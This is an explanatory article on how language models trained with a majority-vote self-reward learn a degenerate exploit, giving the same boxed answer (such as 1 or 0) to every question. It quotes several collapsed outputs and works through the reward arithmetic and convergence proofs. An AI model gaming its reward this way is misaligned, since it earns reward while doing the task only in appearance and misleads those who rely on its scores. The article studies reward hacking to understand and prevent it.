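# How models trained on majority-vote self-reward learn to give the same answer to every question

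## How a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself

A language model that is rewarded for agreeing with itself can learn to give the same final answer, such as 1 or 0, to every question. In several training runs from 2025 and 2026, a model did this and earned nearly full reward while its accuracy fell to almost zero.

These runs used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They differed from other runs in that the score was based on a majority vote among the model's own answers.

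### Reasoning problems with and without an answer key

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can score the answers. For each training question, the model writes several complete responses, or rollouts, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A short program, the answer extractor, reads the final answer from each rollout, usually from a `\boxed{}` expression, and compares it with the answer key. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The program doesn't score the reasoning. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) credits it with substantial gains in mathematics and code.

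Someone has to supply the answer key, but many tasks have no exact answer to check. People can judge responses directly, but as Yang and colleagues point out, this becomes more expensive as the reasoning gets longer and the problems approach expert difficulty. Researchers have therefore tried self-rewards, which a program computes from the model's own outputs. Some self-rewards increase with the model's confidence in what it has written. The one that leads models to give the same answer to every question increases with agreement. The program treats the most common answer among the rollouts as the key.

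Two groups published reinforcement learning methods built on this idea in 2025. In April, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, which trains a model on the test questions it will later answer, without their solutions. In May, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), which uses the same reward. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues ran SRT mainly on ordinary training sets.

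### One training step

A training step is one update of the model's parameters on a batch of questions. Most of the SRT experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialized for mathematics, and batches of 16 questions. The model wrote 32 rollouts for each question, or 512 per batch.

For each question the extractor reads the final answers and counts them. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, the stand-in for the correct one. It need not exceed half of the votes, so "majority" is a loose word for what is strictly a plurality. Every rollout then receives the majority-vote reward:

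r(y) = 1[answer(y) = most common answer]

Here y is a rollout, and 1[ ] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula does not include the correct answer. Replacing "most common answer" with "correct answer" would give the formula for training with an answer key.

Some rollouts contain no answer that the extractor can read. SRT leaves these out of the vote and discards a question if none of its rollouts has a readable answer. TTRL draws 64 rollouts for the vote but trains on only 32 of them, which saves computation.

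The update depends on how a rollout's reward compares with the rewards of the other rollouts for the same question. That difference is the advantage. With n rollouts and the group average as the baseline, it is:

A(yᵢ) = r(yᵢ) − [r(y₁) + r(y₂) + … + r(yₙ)] / n

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The effect grows with the size of the advantage and applies to the whole rollout, both the reasoning and the final answer.

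TTRL's main experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. SRT compares each rollout with the average of the other n − 1, which is equivalent to multiplying the formula above by n/(n − 1). Neither variation can change the sign of the advantage. Shafayat and colleagues also subtract a small penalty from the reward, with a coefficient of 0.001, when the model drifts away from its original version.

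After the update, the model generates the next batch of rollouts, and a new majority vote sets the pseudo-labels. Earlier self-training methods typically voted only once and fine-tuned the model on the winners. In SRT and TTRL, the pseudo-labels change with the model, so a change in the answers it tends to give also changes which answers earn reward.

### A worked example

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for one question. Five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The most common answer, 12, becomes the pseudo-label. The five rollouts that agree with it get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0, so the average reward is 5/8, or 0.625. The table compares the resulting advantages with those an answer key would have produced.

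| Final answer | Rollouts | Majority-vote reward | Advantage from the vote | Advantage if the key says 12 | Advantage if the key says 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| 15 | 2 | 0 | −0.625 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −0.625 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

If 12 is right, the vote assigns the same rewards as an answer key would, so the two kinds of training are identical on this question. If 15 is right, seven of the eight rewards are wrong, and only the rollout that ended in 9 is rewarded correctly. The update then makes the wrong answer more likely and suppresses the two rollouts that found the right one.

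In a middle case, the correct answer is 20 but no rollout found it. The pseudo-label is wrong, but the rollouts ending in 15 and 9 are still correctly given 0, so three of the eight rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit" and use it to explain why TTRL works on hard problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students, the first votes picked the right answer for only 37 percent of the questions, yet 92 percent of the individual rewards were correct. The wrong answers were scattered, and the most common answer to a question made up just 16.6 percent of the model's answers. A rough calculation gives a similar figure of about 90 percent, since all rewards are right on the 37 percent of questions with a correct vote, and about 83 percent are right on the rest if hardly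 any rollout there was correct.

That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. In the middle case, the five rollouts ending in 12 are the only ones with a positive advantage, and they are all wrong. Most of the rewards on a question can therefore be correct while training makes a wrong answer more likely. *From the Inside Out* (2026) disputes the Lucky Hit reading on related grounds and argues that the model is learning to be consistent, whether or not it is correct. Its evidence is a comparison on AIME 2024 using Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model. The share of rollouts that gave the pseudo-label rose much faster under the majority-vote reward than under training with true answers. Accuracy began to level off around step 125, after that share had reached its ceiling, but it did not crash. The comparison supports the claim that the majority-vote reward increases agreement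 faster than learning the correct answers would, but it does not show how much harm this does.

A model trains on many questions at once, and reward errors on individual questions may matter less than what those errors have in common. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the difference between the voted reward and the true reward has a component shared across questions.

### Why the method helps at first

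The case for trusting the vote predates both methods. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 responses to each question and kept the most common final answer, without any training. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model rose from 56.5 percent with a single response to 74.4 percent with the vote. They reasoned that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones.

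Majority voting amplifies the lead of a model's most common answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 40 percent of its rollouts and spreads the other 60 percent evenly over six wrong answers. A vote among 32 rollouts is then right nearly always, because the correct answer gets about 13 votes on average and each wrong one about three. By the same arithmetic, if a wrong answer is the most common, the vote picks it nearly always, even though single rollouts are sometimes right.

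Shafayat and colleagues expect their method to produce useful learning as long as the majority vote is more accurate than the average single rollout. They call this difference a generation-verification gap. While the gap lasts, training makes single rollouts agree with the vote more often, and if the model improves, later votes improve too.

The first results were good. Zuo and colleagues reported in April 2025 that TTRL had raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. In a run with a smaller model on another set of competition problems, the trained model's single responses were on average over 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so the model had done more than copy its initial pseudo-labels. A month later, Shafayat and colleagues reported that SRT at its peak had roughly doubled the base model's average accuracy on three held-out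 competition tests with each of three training sets. With two of the sets, SRT matched training on true answers. With the third and hardest, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy rose to about 75 percent of the final level reached with true answers, then fell.

The benefit depends on what the model can already do. Zuo and colleagues split the MATH-500 benchmark into its five difficulty levels and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each level separately. Accuracy rose from 25.9 to 71.2 percent on the easiest level, but only from 22.3 to 39.2 percent on the hardest. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and science questions. Under the majority-vote reward, only the models specialized for mathematics made lasting gains.

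Nobody seems to have expected at first that models would learn to give the same answer to every question. Zuo and colleagues wrote that majority voting "mitigates reward hacking", in which a model earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. The failures they reported came from badly chosen training settings and from questions too hard for the model. In the failed runs, the outputs stayed highly varied throughout instead of settling on one answer.

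### What counts as the exploit

In the degenerate consistency exploit, a model learns to earn the majority-vote reward by giving a final answer that does not depend on the question. This exploit can take several forms.

After 1,200 steps of the SRT run on DAPO, the model had lost its reasoning as well as its accuracy, and it answered every prompt with a few incoherent words or symbols and `\boxed{1}`. By contrast, Qwen2.5-3B, which Rahman and colleagues trained on science questions, still worked through problems at step 846 and reached the right result, but then gave `\boxed{0}` as its final answer. It did this on a chemistry question, after correctly calculating 68.4 grams of sucrose, and on a question about a rotating wheel. The reasoning in these two rollouts had little wrong with it.

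The reward rule also allows a third form, in which the answer satisfies the format but has no content, such as an empty box or a placeholder. If the extractor accepts that string and finds it in every rollout, the reward is 1.

A model that gives the same answer to every question is right only on questions whose correct answer happens to match. Matches are rare when answers can be any number, so accuracy drops close to zero, but they are more common when the model chooses from a short list of options. In small-scale runs on 64 questions, *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports a collapse after which the model's most likely answer was the same letter for every question. Accuracy was then 0.12, close to the 0.10 expected from random guessing among ten letters.

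The exploit is easy to confuse with a more ordinary failure, a wrong consensus on a particular question. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a false but popular answer wins the vote, earns the reward, and takes a larger share of the votes in the next round. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats the reward as reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. In the worked example, all eight rollouts would eventually answer 12 although the key gives 15. The model would then have reached unanimity, the state in which all rollouts for one question give the same final answer. But it could still give different answers to other questions, such as 7 or 340, and often be correct.

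Unanimity can be harmless. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, it ended up giving the same response every time to nearly every question, and its accuracy stayed high. Once all rollouts for a question agree, the average reward is 1 and every advantage is 0, so training on that question no longer changes the model.

The exploit can be detected from the top-answer share, which is the fraction of final answers across all questions that match the most common one. A model that is unanimous on each of 30 questions, with a different answer to each, has a top-answer share of about 3 percent, while a model that answers 1 every time has a share of 100 percent. Agreement within a question can't distinguish the two models because it is complete in both, so they get the same majority-vote reward.

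Much of the literature uses "collapse" for both failures. It is safest to use the word only for the symptom, a sharp fall in true accuracy while the self-reward rises, whether or not the model gives every question the same answer. Reward and accuracy curves are enough to establish a collapse in this sense, but identifying which failure caused it requires reading the model's written answers.

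## Recorded cases: what the collapsed models wrote

Three research groups have published responses or answer counts from models that settled on one final answer under the majority-vote reward. Shafayat and colleagues (2025) printed three such responses, and Rahman and colleagues (2026) printed two more. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports counts of the final answers that a model gave throughout a training run.

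### Random words around a boxed 1

The SRT run that collapsed trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, whose problems come mainly from AoPS, a training platform for mathematics competitions. The program sampled each token (a word or piece of a word) according to the model's unmodified probabilities and cut responses off at 3,072 tokens. By step 1,200, at 16 questions per step, the model had trained on 19,200 questions, or about 1.1 passes through the set. It had seen most questions only once, so repeated training on the same wrong pseudo-labels cannot explain what it wrote.

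Shafayat and colleagues compare responses to three questions before training and after 1,200 steps. One question asks how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The untrained model noted that the square root of 2023 is about 44.98 and that the number being squared must itself be divisible by 5, which is a sound start towards the correct answer, 8. Another asks for the value of 2³ − 1³ + 4³ − 3³ and so on up to 18³ − 17³. Here the untrained model wrote some code and answered 4046. That is wrong (the sum is 3159), but it was at least an attempt at that particular sum. After training, the whole response was:

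`drained, \boxed{1} Zac MemoryStream`

The other two responses were just as short. One had the word "espionage" before the box and the other had a row of slashes, and both boxes contained a 1.

Shafayat and colleagues describe the text around the box as essentially random. Its entropy was very high, meaning the model spread its probability over many possible next words. Only the boxed answer was predictable. Nothing in the training favored sensible words around the box except the small penalty for drifting from the original model.

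Three responses show that the behavior occurred, but not how widespread it was. In the appendix, the researchers write that the model answered 1 for all prompts, while in the main text they more cautiously call the answer "nearly independent" of the prompt. Both statements rest on their own reading of the outputs, and they published no count. The training reward jumped close to its maximum as accuracy fell, but it would have done the same if the model's samples had all agreed on a different wrong answer for each question.

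### Correct working, then 0

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on 1,024 questions from physics, chemistry and biology. Each step used 64 questions. The vote used sixteen rollouts per question, and the update used the first eight. The Math-Verify library compared the answers, and the model earned no extra reward for correct formatting.

The researchers had also sampled 16 responses to each candidate question from the original model and removed every question that it solved all 16 times or not at all. The model could therefore solve each remaining question at least occasionally, so questions beyond its ability don't explain why it ended up giving a constant answer.

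The two printed rollouts, on sucrose and on a rotating wheel, come from step 846. The sucrose question asked how much to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a mole fraction of 0.0348, and the model multiplied 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole to get the correct 68.4 grams. In the other question, a constant torque τ₀ drove the wheel against a resistance of k times its speed, and the model derived the correct maximum speed, τ₀/k. Both rollouts still gave 0 as their final answer. They received the full reward of 1 because every other rollout for the same question had also answered 0.

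By step 846 the model would have seen each of its 1,024 questions about 53 times. So a constant answer appeared both in a run where almost all the questions were new and in one that repeated its questions many times.

The paper refers to a step 846, but its general settings give every run only 496 updates. The main text also reports the collapse on science questions for Qwen2.5-3B, whereas an appendix describes one for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both models may have collapsed, or one of the names may be a mistake. These discrepancies cast little doubt on the rollouts themselves, but they make it hard to match the rollouts to a particular training curve. The paper prints only a line of reasoning from each rollout, so readers cannot check the researchers' judgment that the rest was coherent.

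### Counting the answers

Ye and colleagues took measurements across questions, which the other two studies did not. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. In their standard setup, each step used 128 questions with eight rollouts each, for a total of 1,024 responses. At every step they recorded the top-answer share, the share of answers equal to 1, the accuracy and the average reward.

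Over the last 50 steps, the top-answer share and the share of answers equal to 1 both approached 100 percent, so nearly every response to every question gave 1 as the answer. Over the whole run, accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent, while the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996.

A majority-vote reward cannot exceed 1, so these reward figures must include something else. In their own method, Ye and colleagues give a response an extra point if it contains a readable boxed answer. They mention only the vote when describing the majority-vote run, but that run most likely included the same extra point, which would make the maximum reward 2.

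On that reading, a total reward of 1.996 means that at least 99.6 percent of the responses had a readable box and at least 99.6 percent agreed with the majority, because neither part of the reward can average more than 1. Agreement was much lower at the start of training. It must have been at least 44 percent, because the most common answer to a question is at least as common as the correct one. It can hardly have been above 68 percent, because a response needs a readable answer to match the vote, so every matching response earns both points.

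The paper contains two further plots of answer diversity. One counts the distinct final answers in a whole batch. Ye and colleagues report that the model converged to the same answer across entire batches and then across different batches, which is direct evidence that its answer did not depend on the question. The other plot is less informative. According to its caption, it shows the number of distinct answers per sample falling to about one. If "sample" means a single question, any model that always gives the same answer to a given question would produce that curve, even if its answers differed between questions.

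### What a constant answer has to score

A model that always answers 1 should score exactly the share of questions whose correct answer is 1. Ye and colleagues report that this share was about 2.4 percent, or roughly 180 of the 7,500 problems if it refers to the whole training set. The model's final accuracy of 2.4 percent equals this share to the precision given, so the questions whose answer happens to be 1 are enough to account for its remaining correct answers.

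The check still works if a few responses contain other answers. If 99 percent of responses answer 1 and all the others are correct, accuracy can be at most one percentage point above the share of questions whose answer is 1. A model that still solved the easy problems would score well above that.

Other failures would produce a different accuracy. A model that had stopped writing readable answers would score 0. A model whose samples agreed on each question, but with different answers to different questions, would score the fraction of those answers that were right, and there is no reason to expect that fraction to be 2.4 percent. The accuracy and the answer shares come from the same rollouts, so their agreement shows only that the measurements are consistent with each other and does not replicate the result.

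Low accuracy alone is not enough to identify the exploit, as some other runs in the paper show. In these runs, a second model scored the reasoning steps, and there was no majority vote. Accuracy on separate MATH problems fell to 2.2 percent in one run and 0.0 percent in two others. If about 2.4 percent of those problems also have the answer 1, a model that always answers 1 could have scored 2.2 percent but not 0.0, so the two models that scored 0.0 must have failed in some other way.

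### Whether the reasoning survives

The three cases have the constant answer in common, but they differ in what comes before it.

| | Shafayat and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Training questions | 17,398 competition problems | 1,024 science questions | 7,500 MATH problems |
| Questions per step | 16 | 64 | 128 |
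| Rollouts per question | 32 | 16 vote, 8 used in the update | 8 |
| Coefficient of the drift penalty | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Constant answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reasoning | Replaced by random words | Correct in both excerpts | Correct in one printed response |
| Evidence | Three responses | Two responses | Answer counts and one response |

Ye and colleagues print one response from a model trained with the majority-vote reward. The question asks for the sum of the two x-values at which the graph of a fraction with denominator 3x² + 5x + 2 has vertical asymptotes. The model correctly found the roots, −2/3 and −1, and their sum, −5/3, but on the next line it gave 1 as the answer. The paper does not name the model or the training step, so the response may not come from the run with the answer counts, but it follows the same pattern as the sucrose rollout.

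Measurements of drift agree with the printed responses. Both groups used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's. Ye and colleagues calculated it separately for the answer and the reasoning. In the majority-vote run, it rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. Shafayat and colleagues averaged it over all tokens. In their run, the drift affected the whole response, and the average shot up just as accuracy began to fall.

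Ye and colleagues argue that the first pattern arises because the drift penalty adds up over every token the model changes, while the majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer. Changing only the answer therefore earns the full reward with the smallest penalty. This explanation also fits the sucrose rollout, but the SRT run had a drift penalty too, and its reasoning still disappeared.

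Comparing these three runs cannot isolate the cause of the difference, because they vary in model, data and learning algorithm as well as in the penalty. Shafayat and colleagues used a penalty coefficient one fifth the size of Ye and colleagues', which might explain it, but Rahman and colleagues used the same small coefficient and their model still reasoned correctly. Shafayat and colleagues also subtracted the penalty from the reward, whereas the other two groups made it a separate term in the training objective.

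Another possibility is that the model passed through an earlier stage in which it still reasoned properly but gave 1 as its boxed answer. Shafayat and colleagues print responses from before training and from step 1,200, but accuracy had started to fall several hundred steps before that. Responses from the intermediate steps would show whether this stage occurred.

Someone checking a model by hand can see at a glance that an SRT response has gone wrong, but the science rollouts look competent until the last line. A reviewer who assessed only the reasoning would pass them. Near-zero accuracy may also exaggerate how much a model has lost. Qwen2.5-3B still worked out the mass of sucrose correctly, but its score reflects only its final answer. However, two excerpts are too few to show how often its reasoning remained correct.

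### Why 1 and 0

None of the three studies explains why the models converged on these particular numbers. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same response to every prompt earns the maximum reward, but that would be true of 7 or 340 as well as 1. Rahman and colleagues report the 0 without discussing why the model chose it.

Ye and colleagues come closest to explaining why a model settles on a particular answer. They argue that an answer that wins the vote more often than others early in training becomes more likely on all questions, and so wins even more often. That would favor whatever answer the model gave most often before training. In mathematics, 1 is a plausible candidate because small whole numbers are common answers, and it is also short and easy for any extractor to read. One could test this by tallying the original model's answers and checking whether the most common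 one goes on to win, or by training only on questions whose correct answer isn't 1. The published figures include the share of correct answers equal to 1, but not a tally of the original model's answers.

The 0 in the science run fits this account less well. Zero is an unlikely answer to a question about how much sugar to weigh out, and it cannot answer a question that asks for a formula. It may still have been a common answer elsewhere in the training set, or a frequent wrong answer from the original model.

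All three models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the tendency to answer 1 or 0 could be specific to that family. Three cases are too few to say whether other models would settle on the same numbers.

### Letters, dots and missing answers

With multiple-choice questions, the constant answer can be a letter. In the small runs on 64 questions mentioned earlier, the same letter ended up as the most likely answer to every question. That evidence comes from the model's answer probabilities, so it doesn't show what a full response looked like.

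A model trained with a different reward also learned to give answers without any content. Ye and colleagues trained it on WritingBench, a set of open-ended writing tasks, and rewarded it for being certain about the words of its answer. The model had to put its reasoning and its answer in separately marked parts of the response. Eventually it wrote only three dots in the answer part for nearly all inputs, and its score approached zero. This isn't a case of the degenerate consistency exploit because no vote took place, but three dots could also win a vote if the extractor accepted them.

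A model is less likely to earn reward by leaving out the answer altogether. Under SRT's rule for unreadable responses, a model that never wrote a box would receive no reward and no updates. If the reward included a format point like the one Ye and colleagues describe, a response without a box would lose it. An empty box might still earn reward, because some extractors may read it as a valid, blank answer, but none of the responses printed in the three studies contains an empty box.

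### Larger models and other families

The models with a documented constant answer have between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Some other models also collapsed, possibly through the same exploit. Shafayat and colleagues report that the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-14B-Base collapsed when they trained it on DAPO, and Rahman and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its majority-vote reward rose. The papers give rewards and accuracy for these runs, but those are not enough to identify the exploit.

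The papers print only six responses from models trained into this pattern, and the researchers chose them as illustrations. These responses show that the exploit exists, but they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs. The answer counts are less vulnerable to selective quotation because they cover all the sampled responses in the run, but they describe only one model on one dataset.

Most of the researchers worked at universities, though one was independent and one worked at Google. They trained models that anyone can download. None of the three papers describes a company training its own large model, so they don't show whether developers of such models have encountered the exploit or whether it would take the same form in those models.

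## Analysis of the reward: why uniform wrong answers cost nothing

The collapsed models earned nearly full reward for answers that were almost always wrong. The majority-vote reward formula explains this, because a wrong answer shared by every rollout earns exactly as much as a correct one. The formula does not explain why a model would learn to give the same answer to different questions, and neither do two published proofs about the outcome of this kind of training.

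### From vote counts to expected reward

Let p(a) be the probability that one rollout for a given question ends in the answer a. The average reward on that question is the number of rollouts with the most common answer, divided by the number of rollouts. As the number of rollouts grows, each answer's share of the sample approaches its probability, so the average reward approaches

J = max p(a),

the probability of the model's most likely answer. With few rollouts the average is somewhat higher, because chance alone puts some answer ahead. A model that spread its answers evenly over a hundred options would still earn at least 1/8 with eight rollouts.

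Training with an answer key maximizes a different quantity, the probability of the correct answer. Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question, the correct one with probability q and a wrong one with probability 1 − q. With an answer key, the average reward is q. With a majority vote, it is the larger of q and 1 − q, which is 1 at q = 0, falls to 0.5 at q = 0.5 and rises back to 1 at q = 1. A model that starts at q = 0.4 gets an average reward of 0.6 from the vote, and raising q would lower that reward until q passed 0.5. The training algorithm moves q in the direction that increases the reward, which here is towards 0.

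Unanimity raises the reward most on hard questions. A model that already gives one answer 95 percent of the time gains only 0.05 in reward by becoming unanimous, while a model that gives its most common answer 30 percent of the time gains 0.7. The majority vote is also least reliable on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with benchmark difficulty.

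### Renaming the answers

The reward does not depend at all on which answer is correct. If, across all the rollouts for one question, every final answer of 8 became a 1 and every 1 became an 8, the two answers would trade vote counts, but each rollout would get the same reward and the same advantage as before.

Suppose a model solves every problem in DAPO, and we swap the correct answer to each question with 1. Its answer to the question about perfect squares changes from 8 to 1, and its answer to the question about differences of cubes changes from 3159 to 1. The resulting model answers 1 to everything, and each of its rollouts gets the same reward as before. Adding one to each correct answer instead would give a third model that is wrong on every question and still gets the same rewards.

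The reward contains no information about the correct answers beyond what the starting model had. If training shifts the model's answers away from the correct ones, the next vote is taken over the shifted answers, and nothing in the reward preserves the earlier ones.

Repetition across questions would change the reward only if the program compared rollouts for different questions, and neither SRT nor TTRL makes that comparison.

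A constant answer is one of many ways to earn full reward. In the small runs, with 64 questions and ten possible letters, there are 10⁶⁴ ways to choose one letter per question, and a model that consistently followed any of them would earn full reward. Only one of these is correct on every question, and only ten give the same letter every time. Shafayat and colleagues expect a model to end up with the constant answer when that is easier to learn than solving the problems. This is reasonable, but it depends on how models learn, because the reward is the same in all 10⁶⁴ cases.

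### One correct rollout among sixteen

Once most rollouts for a question give the constant answer, training penalizes any rollout that gives a different one. Suppose 15 of a model's 16 rollouts end in the constant answer 1 and the other ends in the correct answer. The average reward is 15/16, or 0.9375, and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.242. The table gives the advantages with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

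| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Advantage | Advantage after division | The same with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The constant, 1 | 15 | 1 | +0.06 | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| The correct answer | 1 | 0 | −0.94 | −3.87 | +3.87 |

The vote exactly reverses the correct update. The single correct rollout also gets an advantage fifteen times as large in magnitude as any other in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this more severe in larger groups. One dissenting rollout gets an advantage of −5.6 in a group of 32 and −7.9 in a group of 64.

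The model could escape the uniform wrong answer only if the correct answer won a vote by chance. If the correct answer has a probability of 1/16, it appears in more than half of 16 rollouts about once in nine million votes. More often it appears once or twice, and training makes it rarer. Once it stops appearing, the rollouts are unanimous, and the vote does nothing to move the model away from the wrong answer.

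The same advantages may explain how correct reasoning can survive before a wrong answer, as it did in the sucrose rollout. Suppose all 16 rollouts contain the same working and differ only in the last line. The positive advantages add up to 15 × 0.0625 = 0.9375, and the one negative advantage cancels them. The update then has no net effect on the working, but it moves the last line towards the constant. Real rollouts also differ in their working, so the cancellation is only approximate.

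### Would a penalty for drift prevent it?

Most of these runs include a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and a model that gives 1 as the mass of sugar to weigh out has clearly drifted. The objective is then

average reward − β × KL(trained model, original model),

where β is the penalty coefficient and the KL divergence is measured in nats, units based on the natural logarithm.

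Suppose the original model answers 1 to a question in 2 percent of its rollouts, and the trained model does so every time. The divergence is then at least ln(1/0.02), or about 3.9 nats. It equals this minimum if the trained model gives the original model's responses that answer 1, in the same relative proportions. At SRT's coefficient of 0.001, the minimum penalty is about 0.004. If the most common answer previously appeared in 60 percent of the rollouts, unanimity raises the reward by 0.4, about a hundred times as much.

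The result depends little on the 2 percent. Even an answer that the original model gave once in a million rollouts would incur a penalty of 13.8 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.014.

The penalty does make a constant answer slightly worse than the question's own most popular answer. If the original model gave that popular answer 40 percent of the time, a model that always gives it diverges from the original by 0.9 nats, 3.0 fewer than with the constant answer. At a coefficient of 0.001, the difference in penalty is 0.003, about what one or two rollouts contribute to the average reward of an SRT batch.

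A larger coefficient would matter. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty when the same answer keeps winning the vote. If that answer starts with probability p, its best probability is

p* = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The next table applies the formula to an answer that starts at 2 percent, like the constant above, and to one that starts at 40 percent.

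| Coefficient β | Minimum penalty for making a 2% answer certain | Best probability, starting at 2% | Best probability, starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (SRT; Rahman and colleagues) | 0.004 | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.005 (Ye and colleagues) | 0.02 | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 53% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 13% | 83% |

Keeping the 2 percent answer below half of the rollouts would require a penalty coefficient of about 0.26, more than 250 times SRT's. That penalty would equally suppress a correct answer that the model finds in 2 percent of its attempts, because the formula depends only on an answer's starting probability and not on whether it is correct. Training on hard questions is supposed to reinforce these rare correct answers. In experiments with five kinds of self-reward, He and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty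 and three other settings. Training eventually degraded under nearly all the settings, later under some than others.

The minimum of 3.9 nats applies to a model that changes only how often it reaches each answer. Replacing the text produces a larger divergence, because divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. A 1,000-token response that drifts by an average of 1 nat per token diverges by 1,000 nats, and at a coefficient of 0.001 the penalty equals the entire reward. For a ten-token response that drifts by 10 nats per token, the penalty is only 0.1. The collapsed SRT model wrote responses of roughly ten tokens, so it could abandon its reasoning and still earn a higher net reward wherever its rollouts had previously agreed less than 90 percent of the time. These figures assume that the program sums the penalty over tokens. If it averages instead, the two penalties shrink to 0.001 and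 0.01, and even a complete change of text barely reduces the reward.

### What the answer extractor adds

The vote counts the strings that the extractor returns, so the rules for extracting and comparing answers also affect which answer wins. He et al. note that agreement-based rewards can be used only on tasks that have a suitable extractor and comparison rule.

An extractor that compares answers as text splits the vote for any answer with several written forms. Suppose five of 16 rollouts end in 1/2, three in 0.5, six in 1 and two in other numbers. One half wins with eight votes if the extractor compares mathematical values, but 1 wins by six to five if it compares text. Small whole numbers rarely lose votes in this way, which gives constants such as 1 and 0 a small advantage over fractions and formulas. The exploit does not require this advantage. Rahman and colleagues used Math-Verify,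 which compares values, and their model still converged on 0.

SRT leaves rollouts without a readable answer out of the vote, and under the reward formula they earn 0 because they cannot match the pseudo-label. A few readable rollouts can therefore decide the vote. Suppose 28 of 32 rollouts reach the limit of 3,072 tokens before they box an answer, three guess 1, and one gives the correct answer. The pseudo-label is then 1 and the average reward is 3/32, so the three guesses each get an advantage of +0.91, while the unfinished attempts and the correct answer each get −0.09. On questions that need long solutions, this favors responses that box an answer early. How much this contributed to the collapse on DAPO would depend on how many rollouts reached the token limit before boxing an answer.

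### Two convergence proofs

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, recognized the exploit in June 2025. Their introduction gives the example of a model that outputs 0 for all mathematics problems and so deceives the majority vote. They also proved a result about the reward, which they call Proposition 1. For a given prompt, let y* be the model's most likely response, and let the reward be 1 for the most common response in the sample and 0 for the rest. The proposition has two parts:

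- As gradient ascent on this reward proceeds, the probability of y* converges to 1.
- If y* is not the correct answer, reward hacking will happen.

The proof uses a simplified model, called a tabular policy, in which every possible response to a prompt has its own adjustable score, and a higher score means a higher probability. If training proceeds in very small steps without sampling noise, and the drift penalty is small enough to ignore (its coefficient was 0.0001 in the experiments), each score changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage.

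If y* has probability 0.4, the average reward is 0.4 and the score of y* rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Another answer with probability 0.3 gets no reward, so its score falls at a rate of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The gap keeps widening until y* has all the probability.

In this simplified model, each prompt has its own scores, so training on one question cannot change the answer to another. The model would end up giving the same answer to every question only if that answer had been the most likely one for each question from the start. Proposition 1 therefore explains unanimity, even on a wrong answer, but not how a model comes to output 0 for all problems.

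He and colleagues proved a similar result for repeated rounds of voting and updating. Their Theorem 1 has two assumptions:

- **Majority stability:** the most common answer to the question stays the same throughout training. They expect this to hold when the number of rollouts is large enough.
- **Effective learning:** each update increases the probability of the majority answer.

Under these assumptions, the probability of the majority answer converges to 1. The model ends up writing only its original responses that led to the initial majority answer, in their original proportions. This same outcome incurs the minimum of 3.9 nats in the penalty calculation.

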